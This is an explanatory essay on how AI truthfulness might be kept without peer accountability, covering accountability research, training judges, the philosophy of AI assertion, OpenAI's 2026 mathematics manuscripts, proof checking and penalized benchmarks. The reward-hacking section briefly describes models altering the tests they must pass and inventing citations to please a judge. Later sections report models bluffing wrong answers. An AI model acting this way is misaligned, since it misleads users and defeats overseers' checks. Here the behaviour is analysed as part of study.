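# What can stand in for peer accountability in keeping an AI system's claims truthful

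## How the scrutiny of peers restrains human claims

Peer accountability is the pressure on a speaker whose claims competent others examine and whose standing depends on the result. Scientists work under it when they publish, and so do doctors when they present a case to colleagues. Many people now get factual answers from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types, and these have no such standing to lose. A confident error is a false claim stated with high confidence, in words or as a number. Suppose a chemist publishes one, and other laboratories try to repeat the result, fail, and say so in print. Readers then discount what that chemist writes for years. A chatbot that makes the same error to one user will answer the next just as it would have anyway.

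Several conditions must hold for peer scrutiny to restrain a chemist's claims. The chemist must publish under a lasting name, so that an error in one paper makes readers trust later claims less. Some critics must know enough chemistry to find the error and gain something by finding it. There must be a record, so that the chemist cannot later deny the claim. The damage to the chemist's reputation must grow with the confidence of the claim, as it does because "we have shown" is harder to walk back than "these data hint". Finally, the chemist must know all this beforehand, and so run one more control experiment before submitting. This anticipation probably accounts for much of the restraint, because peers never check most published work.

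Theorists of science have treated peer scrutiny as part of what makes science reliable. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton named organized skepticism as one of four norms of science. The philosopher Helen Longino later argued that scientists' background assumptions influence their choice of theories, and that only criticism between people with different points of view can correct for this. A community that meets her conditions has recognised places for criticism, shared standards, members who change their minds in response to criticism, and rough equality of intellectual authority. Earlier philosophers disagreed about what criticism achieves: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Karl Popper thought its function was to eliminate false theories, whereas John Stuart Mill thought it could also improve them. A substitute for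 peers that only detects errors would serve the function Popper described, but it would not improve theories as Mill thought criticism could.

### When having to answer to others improves judgment

Psychologists have tested whether scrutiny works as these accounts say it should, and found that it helps under rather narrow conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people think more self-critically mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and asks how the speaker reached the judgment instead of only whether it turned out well. In an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock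 said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows why the audience's views matter so much. In its experiment, 325 participants gave opinions on four policy questions, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their answers to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenter told them that this partner was liberal, told them that the partner was conservative, or said nothing about the partner's views. Participants also listed their thoughts on each question, half of them before taking a position and half after. Coders rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7, giving higher scores to people who saw several sides of a question and connected them.

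Among participants who wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, complexity of thinking averaged 1.56 for those who were anonymous and 2.05 for those facing a partner of unknown views. Participants who knew the partner's politics gained much less (1.66 and 1.76) and took the easier course of moving towards the partner's views. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, people expecting a liberal 5.49, and people expecting a conservative 4.37. Among participants who had already committed to a position, accountability made thinking simpler, with averages between 1.32 and 1.47 against 1.64 for the anonymous group, because they spent their effort defending what they had said.

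The differences are modest, and the experiment measures how people think rather than whether they are right, because policy questions have no answer key. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were less overconfident when they expected to have to justify their predictions about others' behaviour, while merely making a task more important increased overconfidence. If that contrast holds, raising the stakes is no substitute for having to justify a claim to someone. But in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found that having people justify how they reached their judgments changed neither their accuracy nor the strategies they used.

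The laboratory case for process accountability also has a problem. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants who had to justify their process usually did not know what the evaluator counted as a good one, whereas those who had to answer for results often knew the standard. The apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come largely from not knowing what the evaluator wants. In an organisation with a known list of approved procedures, people can satisfy the list without thinking any harder.

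The longest test went the other way from the laboratory. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast world events, for instance whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their process, or for both equally. Half of the process score came from working habits such as frequent updating, and the other half from other trained forecasters, who read the written reasons and rated them. The researchers then averaged the forecasts within each group and computed the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The group that answered for accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. Forecasters who answered for nothing scored 0.41, although they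 were a poor match for the rest, having come in by another route and without the training. (Training itself made no significant difference elsewhere in the study, which suggests that accountability explains at least part of the gap.)

In that tournament, scoring forecasters against real events improved their accuracy more than having fellow forecasters judge their reasoning. But forecasters under process accountability, whose reasoning was judged, shared knowledge that did more to improve other forecasters' predictions. Scoring against events also works only when events settle the question soon enough for the score to be useful.

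### What a confident error costs the speaker

The studies above concern speakers, while another group of experiments tests whether listeners really penalize an error more when the speaker was sure. The key idea is calibration, the match between how confident speakers say they are and how often they are right. Claims made with 70% confidence should turn out true 70% of the time. Words can be calibrated too. If listeners take "almost certainly" to mean nineteen times in twenty, then about one such claim in twenty should be false, and a speaker who is never wrong when using the phrase is too timid.

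Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how confidence and error affect a witness's credibility, using testimony about a car accident. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had no bearing on the accident. After that, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

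Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, offer an explanation from the theory of communication for why listeners behave like this. Listeners can be deceived, so they need a reason to accept a message, and a speaker gives them one by accepting a penalty if the message proves unreliable. Expressing confidence is such a commitment, because it makes the message more persuasive and increases the penalty for being wrong. Their experiments support this explanation. As Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) report in *Speaker trustworthiness*, a mistaken speaker lost more when listeners had believed the claim because of the expressed confidence than when they had believed it for other reasons, such as a good record.

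The penalty also depends on whether the speaker had good reason to be sure. In two experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom participants believed depended on whether the witness had been justified, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it. Pozzi and Mazzarella, who open with the example of a witness who confidently names the wrong passenger because that passenger has an identical twin, confirmed this. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who turned out to be right. At their best, peers therefore consider what evidence the speaker had as well as whether the claim was correct, and they give little credit for a lucky guess.

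All of this assumes that listeners can connect a speaker's confidence to a specific claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) showed why this matters in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* In their first experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a task with a cash prize. Both candidates had done a practice round, and one was confident about it while the other was cautious. Half of the participants read a statement in which the confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of other people. The other half saw the candidate's confidence only in a video, through a sprawling posture and an assured voice. At first, 68% of those who read the statement and 69% of those who saw the video chose the confident candidate. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the statement preferred the cautious candidate, while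 67% of those who had seen the video still chose the confident one.

A repetition with 201 people gave much the same result. Tenney and colleagues favour plausible deniability as the explanation, since nobody can say what probability a loud voice stands for or which claim it belongs to. When the researchers tied the manner clearly to a claim that could prove false, the advantage disappeared. A language model's fluent, unhedged prose also conveys assurance without stating any level of it, and the experiment suggests that readers would punish this less than an explicit "I am 95% sure", which critics can hold the speaker to.

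### Where peer scrutiny fails

The same literature contains a good deal of evidence against relying on peers. The clearest problem is conformity. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of working advertising professionals in a simulated copy meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress the information their own constituency would accept over the most accurate information. Beck's interview with Tetlock adds that such shifts may be temporary, with people moving towards an audience's view and returning to their own when it leaves.

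Critics may also share the speaker's mistake. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how reviewers in intelligence agencies miss errors in draft reports because they think too much alike or because someone senior has intimidated them. It also describes herding, in which forecasters stay close to the consensus because they assume nobody can fire all of them. When everyone makes the same error, no one loses standing. Longino's demand for differing viewpoints addresses this weakness, which is also relevant to any scheme in which one language model checks another that learned from much the same text.

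Bold claims can also bring rewards. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) describes an experiment in which people took a demanding test and half of them were told they could earn money by convincing others of their superior performance. That half became privately more confident in their performance before they tried to persuade anybody. The researchers' later summary, *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, reports that higher confidence did help people to persuade. Together with the first choices in the partner experiment, this means that confidence benefits speakers at once and hurts them only later, if somebody checks their claims.

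Listeners can penalize confident errors only if they are able to notice them, and not all listeners are. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Children of five and six did not, although they did use confidence and accuracy as separate cues.

### Reward in training and consequences in use

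A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reward. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a question, and a judge scores the answer. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a claim is correct or which side has won. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The judge may be a person who compares two answers, or a second model that has learned to imitate such comparisons. For arithmetic, a simple program can check the answer against a key.

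Some parts of the chemist's situation have counterparts in AI training. The judge takes the place of the critics, and the developer can choose a scoring formula that makes the loss from a false claim grow with stated confidence. The chemist holds back a weak claim because she anticipates her colleagues' criticism, but the policy need not foresee anything, because the training algorithm has already changed its tendency to make such claims. Whether a low reward amounts to a sanction, meaning a penalty imposed on a speaker for a false or unjustified claim, is a separate question.

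After release, a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed. A user who catches an error corrects it only for that conversation, or at most for later ones if the chatbot keeps notes on its users. The error affects the model's general behaviour only if the developer collects it and trains on it, which takes weeks or months. Users can lose trust in the product and the company can lose customers, but neither loss changes the model's next answer. Nearly all the pressure on a model to be truthful therefore has to come during training, from a judge whose verdicts take the place of real-world consequences.

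That makes a lot depend on the judge, and it removes the condition that most improved human judgment in the 1989 experiment, where participants thought harder when they did not know what the audience wanted to hear. A policy that receives thousands of verdicts from the same judge is under constant pressure to fit that judge's tastes, even if no one meant to teach them. It will probably shift toward those tastes, much as the participants who expected a liberal audience became more liberal.

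### Reward hacking and weak feedback

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting faults in how it is given instead of doing the task. People do this too. Tetlock and Mellers recount how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Earnings rose steadily, but the company was worse off. They expect analysts scored on accuracy to do the same, for example by adding easy questions to their list or reclassifying errors as "almost right". A language model that writes software can hack its reward by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's own errors and biases. A judge who tends to believe long answers with many references will train a policy to write such answers and to cite works that do not exist,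 even if the policy has no intent to deceive.

Judge hacking is a serious problem because often nobody can look up the truth afterwards. Weak feedback means that a claim cannot be checked easily, soon or at all. A long mathematical proof may take specialists months to read, and a forecast for 2040 cannot be checked until then. Tetlock and Mellers list cases where even waiting does not help: a warning that leads a government to prevent the disaster, and so looks false, or a forecast of what would follow from a policy that nobody adopts. In such cases reward can depend only on the judge's opinion, so a persuasive error is rewarded as much as a true answer.

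If nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell whether a method for finding them works. Experimenters therefore simulate this situation with questions whose ground truth they have, meaning the correct answer known independently of the model and the judge, and hide that answer from the judge. The questions might come from an examination, or concern a text that the models can read and the judge cannot. The judge sees only what the models write and gives a verdict. In a training experiment, the reward follows that verdict even when it is wrong. The researchers compare the verdicts with the correct answers only at the end, to count how often the judge was right.

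The method gives a real measurement, but it can have two problems. Researchers may consult the answer key along the way, for instance to pick the best version of a model or to decide when to stop training, which leaks ground truth into a procedure that was supposed to work without it. The second problem, which is harder to remove, is that the test uses only questions somebody has already settled. A judge who merely lacks a text is in a better position than one facing a claim beyond anyone's competence, so a method that helps the first judge may not help the second.

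## Who answers for a false claim made by a model

Philosophers who want to know whether a language model deserves blame for a falsehood usually start by asking whether it makes claims at all. A parrot that squawks "the bank is open on Sundays" has not misled anybody, because it was not telling anyone anything. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* examines an influential view that a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment to its truth. If a model cannot make that commitment, nobody has made it for a chatbot's false answer unless some person or company does.

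### Two requirements for asserting

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that the second requirement follows from assertion being a social practice governed by norms.

A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", it produces whatever tends to follow in text of that kind, which could be "Sydney" if the text resembles a schoolchild's mistaken essay. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. If the goal is correctness, or staying faithful to a set of documents, the outputs may acquire the function of describing the world. Butlin and Viebahn accept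 that such models may meet the first requirement, but hold that they still fail the second because users cannot sanction them. A person can still assert something through a model. A shop owner who lets a chatbot answer questions about refunds may be asserting those answers by proxy, and customers then know to hold the owner to them.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) reaches a harsher conclusion from the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, making a claim commits the speaker to more than the words themselves. Someone who claims that an object is pure copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and owes reasons to anyone who asks. Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim, which Brandom calls deontic scorekeeping. One of his examples is a two-year-old who walks into a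 room and says that the house is on fire. The child has no intention of grabbing a favourite toy and fleeing, and so does not grasp what the sentence commits a speaker to. Adults who do grasp it can suffer for what they claim, because others may criticise them or stop consulting them, and a professional body may punish them for malpractice.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything, because asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible and machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output is not testimony, and that it can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. To show that machines cannot bear responsibility, they argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by looking at a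 face and listening to a voice. Nothing we could observe in a filing cabinet, for example, would count as remorse. They concede that this argument is controversial, but their conclusion about testimony depends only on the widely shared view that machines are not full moral agents, whatever the reason.

### Reliability without assertion

The argument does not support the conclusion that a machine's output gives no reason for belief. People learn the time from clocks, though clocks assert nothing. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models might pass on knowledge in the same way, as indicators that people read rather than informants who tell them things. Almotahari also denies that present models can assert, but for a different reason. Almotahari argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the listener, which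 is a kind of respect, and that we ought to respect those who respect us. Since we owe language models no such respect, they cannot have been showing us any.

Other philosophers think the distinction between a person's assertion and a computer's output makes no practical difference. Airport passengers can find their gate whether an employee or a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion.

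Whether a model can assert is a separate question from whether developers can make its outputs reliable without anyone sanctioning it. A good clock is reliable without asserting anything, and swindlers show that the ability to assert doesn't make a speaker reliable. So even if Butlin and Viebahn are right about assertion, a model could still be correct 99 times in 100. The user's difficulty is knowing how reliable it is. A clock's owner can check it against another clock, and people who have done this often enough stop bothering. A user can't yet check a forecast for 2040, and has little to go on except who stands behind it. Sparrow and Flenady's demand that some person accept responsibility is therefore much more plausible for the forecast than for the time of day.

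### Holding the chatbot itself responsible

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects to passing responsibility to a chatbot's owners. An assertion creates an obligation to a particular listener. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes the truth of that claim to the friend, not to the public at large. In one of Löhr's examples, a chatbot tells a user that a film starts at 8 pm, the user complains that this was wrong, and the chatbot apologises. Löhr argues that we cannot make sense of this exchange without ascribing a broken commitment to the chatbot itself. We can either deny that chatbots speak, which leaves us with no vocabulary for what they do, or broaden the concept of responsibility to cover them, which Löhr prefers.

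Holding the chatbot responsible would settle who should apologise, but it would do little to stop it from giving wrong film times again. The chatbot loses nothing by apologising, and another user who asks an hour later may well get the same wrong answer and the same apology.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that blaming a system makes sense only if it was committed to the norm it broke. Commitment is more than a habit of complying. Committed agents accept criticism when they fall short and try to do better, so they can break a norm and still be accountable for it. A system without that commitment merely conforms when it complies and is incompetent when it fails.

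Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs off a model's internal states, and so proposes testing its behaviour for meta-reflection, the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when internal limits change. For example, if a model that answers medical questions has its computing time cut to a tenth, it might switch to the best method that still fits, perhaps by checking only the claims most likely to be wrong. That would be evidence of a commitment to accuracy, whereas starting its usual full check and running out of time halfway would be evidence against one. The limits at which the model stops adapting well show how strong the commitment is.

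Experimenters could test whether a model keeps doing its best to tell the truth, but the test runs into trouble when feedback is weak. Someone must be able to score the model's answers for truth. If the score really measures a judge's approval, a model could pass by being firmly committed to pleasing the judge.

### Whether a training penalty is a sanction

Anyone who thinks that models can assert has a good reply to Butlin and Viebahn, since developers regularly penalize models for false claims by giving them low rewards in training. In one respect this is stricter than peer scrutiny in science, because every scored answer has a consequence.

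Butlin and Viebahn ask for sanctions by the agents with whom the speaker interacts, but the penalty in training comes from a rater or a program working for the developer. A patient who later reads a wrong dose has no part in it. One could argue that a rater comparing two answers interacts with the model in a limited sense, but an ordinary user can at most press a thumbs-down button.

Training penalties also come at the wrong time. Most of them apply to practice answers that no user reads, whereas a chemist's colleagues respond to claims she has published.

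The largest difference is that the chemist can prepare for a criticism nobody has raised with her before. A policy only retains the tendencies that earlier penalties left in it. These fit the questions and judges used in training, so a new kind of question may call for more caution than they provide. A model that can reason about its own training might predict a penalty, but it might equally infer that nobody is grading the present conversation, while the chemist can rarely be sure that nobody will check her claims.

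Fleig-Goldstein mentions that the right response to a faulty thermostat is repair, not condemnation. A low reward looks much more like repair, since it changes what the system does without requiring the system to accept that it was wrong. The reply therefore does not refute Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement. This may not matter much for truthfulness, because a well-repaired thermostat reads correctly. But truthfulness then depends on the quality of the repair, including whether the judge is right and whether a confident error is penalized more than a hesitant one.

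### A standard for negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed using outside standards and institutions to supply the missing accountability. They pointed out that existing law often depends on the intention to deceive, and that it restrains companies partly by making employees personally liable for lies. Neither the test of intention nor the liability of employees carries over neatly to an AI system.

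"Truthful AI" distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An honest system states only what it believes, and a truthful one states only what is true. The paper adopts truthfulness as the standard because an outsider can check it without settling what it means for a machine to believe something. Honesty also leaves a loophole. If a system is rewarded for stating a falsehood but must also pass an honesty check, the easiest solution is to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls strategic delusion. It rejects a standard based on harm because an investigator would have to trace the effects of each statement.

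No system can be right every time, so the proposed rule forbids only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the evidence at the time made this doubtful, and a good contemporary system would have noticed, the statement is negligent even if the user never takes the drug. If all the evidence supported the claim and a later trial overturned it, the statement was false but not negligent. Listeners in the witness experiments made much the same distinction when they forgave a confident speaker who had strong evidence. The standard would become stricter as systems improved.

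Adjudication bodies would apply it to individual statements that somebody challenged, and certification bodies would apply it to whole systems, assessing whether they were robustly truthful. An industry could set up these bodies itself, or a government could require them. Evans and colleagues also thought that people might accept harsher punishments for AI falsehoods than for human ones, since a machine's right to lie seems less worth protecting.

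They worried that whoever controlled an official judge of truth could use it for propaganda or censorship, and that even an honest judge might turn the errors of its time into lasting rules. They therefore wanted adjudicators to pursue only egregious untruths, give little weight to precedent, and leave AI systems free to propose unusual theories. Judging a system by comparison with its contemporaries creates another weakness. If they have all learned the same mistake, none of them would have recognised it, and an adjudicator who uses them as the standard will find no negligence.

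Developers now routinely filter training text for truthfulness, retrieve facts from trusted sources, train on human feedback and build benchmarks, as Evans and colleagues suggested. Adjudication bodies, which they also proposed, have not become established, so people misled by a chatbot have mostly had to rely on older law. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

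### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily took responsibility for the correctness of proofs produced by an unreleased model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the ten results, but the company declined to name human authors because the arguments had come from the model. When mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had credited earlier work, a spokesperson repeated the commitment and added that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians (Scientific American, *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026).

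A much larger release tested that commitment. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI corrected 14 more within the same 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) adds that these corrections included repaired proofs and restated results, and that OpenAI attached an explanation of the error to each withdrawn paper. A spokesperson promised that the company would keep correcting errors and withdraw whatever it could not fix.

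Journals often take months to do the same, so this corrected the record well. It is less clear that anyone lost anything. The withdrawal had no effect on the model. A mathematician who had to retract three papers the day after posting them would be embarrassed for some time, but for OpenAI they were 0.4% of one release. The company had also protected itself in advance. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company cautioned readers that results without a computer-checked proof might contain mistakes. A warning this general isn't tied to any particular theorem, so no single error makes it false, and it gives readers little help in deciding which proofs to doubt.

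Checking a claim can also take far more effort than producing it. OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, while a referee may need weeks to check a difficult proof. According to the Chinese report, an association of professional mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for this work, called the release a show of power, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, reposted the association's statement. If a developer can publish hundreds of claims with little effort and leave much of the checking to others, taking responsibility for errors will not make it very careful about any one of them.

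### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians usually enforce responsibility through authorship, and they now disagree about how to do so. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, assigns both credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness to specific authors. According to The Next Web's summary, it recommends that mathematicians disclose every use of AI tools, remain personally responsible for their results and refuse authorship to AI systems.

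*Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry, named only "OpenAI" as author. When one of the blog's writers credited the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the achievement belonged to the whole company. A physics paper from February 2026 instead included Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?* This reverses the proxy assertion that Butlin and Viebahn describe, because here a human stood in for the machine.

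Publishers' rules mostly favour the Declaration. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* points out that the Association for Computing Machinery goes further, requiring every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the content and rejecting collective authorship. These rules exclude companies such as OpenAI as well as models. The post also quotes one of the Declaration's authors complaining that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit". A reader commented that credit and blame should go to the same party, and that holding software accountable is pointless because accountability makes no difference to it. Another reader would accept an AI system as a co-author if a human co-author answered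 for everything in the paper.

The second reader's arrangement would probably restrain errors about as well as the Declaration's, because under both a particular person loses standing when the proof fails. A company has far more to lose in total, but its reputation rests on so many things that one bad theorem hardly affects it. A byline that names only the model restrains errors least, unless the developer separately accepts responsibility, because the model has no standing to lose. The question has quickly become pressing, as the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*.

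### What a proof checker adds

Mathematics has another safeguard in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or on how elegant the prose is. If a sign error breaks the argument, some step won't follow, and the program will reject it.

In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that experts had to review research-level proofs before anyone could be confident in them. By August its model was translating each of the ten new arguments into Lean. The results in the October release were checked to varying degrees, and some had no formal proof. When a result does have one, a reader who distrusts OpenAI can run the check themselves. Like a clock, the check is reliable without making assertions or facing sanctions,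 and it is better than a clock because the user does not need a track record to trust it.

Lean's check does not cover whether a formal theorem means what people take it to mean. Suppose someone trying to prove a statement about prime numbers accidentally defines "prime" to include 1. Lean will correctly certify the proof, but the theorem proved is not the one the person intended. The Leiden Declaration warns about this gap between what the computer encodes and what mathematicians understand by it. Someone competent still has to read the definitions and answer for them, although that is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

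Few fields can use the method, because everything that supports the claim has to be inside the formal text. Engineers can use it to prove that a program meets its specification. A computer can also check the arithmetic of a drug trial, but it cannot prove from axioms that the nurses recorded the deaths correctly. Claims in medicine or history rest on chains of testimony and institutional approval. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes how speakers exploit the trust that such chains create, for instance by leaving things out or keeping a claim vague. It proposes audits that follow the chain back link by link. An auditor of the drug trial would still have to decide whether to believe the person at the hospital who filled in the forms.

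## Training rewards that charge for confident wrong answers

Where no proof checker can help, a model's truthfulness depends mostly on its training rewards, and the usual reward encourages bluffing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact). Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance is above zero. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

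Some errors of this kind are bound to arise when a model first learns from text, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but is unlikely to if developers are aiming for high scores on tests that give no credit for declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no such credit, and the tenth might rate an honest "I don't know" below a fluent answer with errors. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

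The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. "I don't know" scores 0 points, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t), where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right, it scores p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 75% sure then averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points by answering, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in this way. The penalty is the same however confident the answer sounds, so a model shows its confidence only by choosing whether to answer.

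### Benchmarks that subtract points

Kalai and colleagues wanted to add the penalty to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) came close to this by introducing a benchmark of difficult factual questions on which a wrong guess scores worse than an abstention. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets 0. A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, as in the exam rule with t = 0.5.

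That penalty is mild, so a model that knows a lot can offset many wrong guesses with right answers. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place. Yet when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 54 questions in 100 right and 40 wrong scores 14, the same as a model that gets 34 right and 20 wrong and declines the rest. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, they would score −66 and −26.

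Bluffing has since become much rarer among the best performers. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon with a hallucination rate of 4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. Nobody has shown that the benchmark caused the change, and the rate means little without accuracy, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Both measures now count in the firm's overall ranking. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* describes the version of 2 November 2026, in which accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination 5%. The smaller weight penalizes wrong answers more than it appears to, because the hallucination rate is a share of missed questions only. For a model that misses half of the questions and seldom bluffs, one more wrong answer lowers the total about as much as one more right answer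 raises it.

### Whether models heed a stated penalty

A penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question, is the closest thing a model has to the chemist's expectation of criticism. A model could respond by abstaining more often when the penalty is higher.

Most of the models that researchers have tested rarely abstain, even when a wrong answer carries a large penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models school arithmetic, medical examination questions and graduate-level science questions, and told them that a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made hardly any difference.

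In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same indifference and also asked the models how sure they were. Stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. This is correct, since raising the stakes does not change the chance of being right, though the paper treats it as part of the failure. The problem was that the models did not act on their stated confidence. Even explicitly instructing them to use it in deciding whether to answer had almost no effect. The researchers then applied the correct cutoff to the stated confidence themselves, which improved all ten models' scores on a very hard examination with penalties of 10 points or more. Still, none scored above 0, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high (Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89% and was off by about 50 percentage points).

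Researchers can also mistake a model's reaction to wording for a reaction to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold barely affected their choices.

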